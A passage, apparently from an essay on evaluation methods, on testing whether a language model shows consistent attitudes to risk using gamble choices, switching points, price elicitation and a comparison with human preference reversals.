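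That switching point also predicts other choices. If the chance of winning $4,000 fell from 80% to 50%, the square-root chooser should switch at $1,000 and the expected-value maximiser at $2,000. A model that switched near $2,560 in the first case and $1,000 in the second would have shown the same attitude to risk in both gambles. The test should use unfamiliar amounts, because a model may have memorised the famous ones, and should present the options in both orders and with different labels.

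A stronger test would also ask for prices and describe the odds in words or as past results. It should include changes like the 20-toss limit, which make an option worse for everyone, because a higher bid after such a change would be inconsistent with any preference for more money.

People would not pass all of these tests either. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, participants chose between gambles with a good chance of a modest prize and a small chance of a larger one. They chose the likelier prize both times in 66% of pairs, yet bid more for the larger prize in 61%. If we still accept that people have preferences, we should not demand perfect consistency from a model. It is fairer to compare how much the model's answers shift with how much people's answers shift under the same changes.
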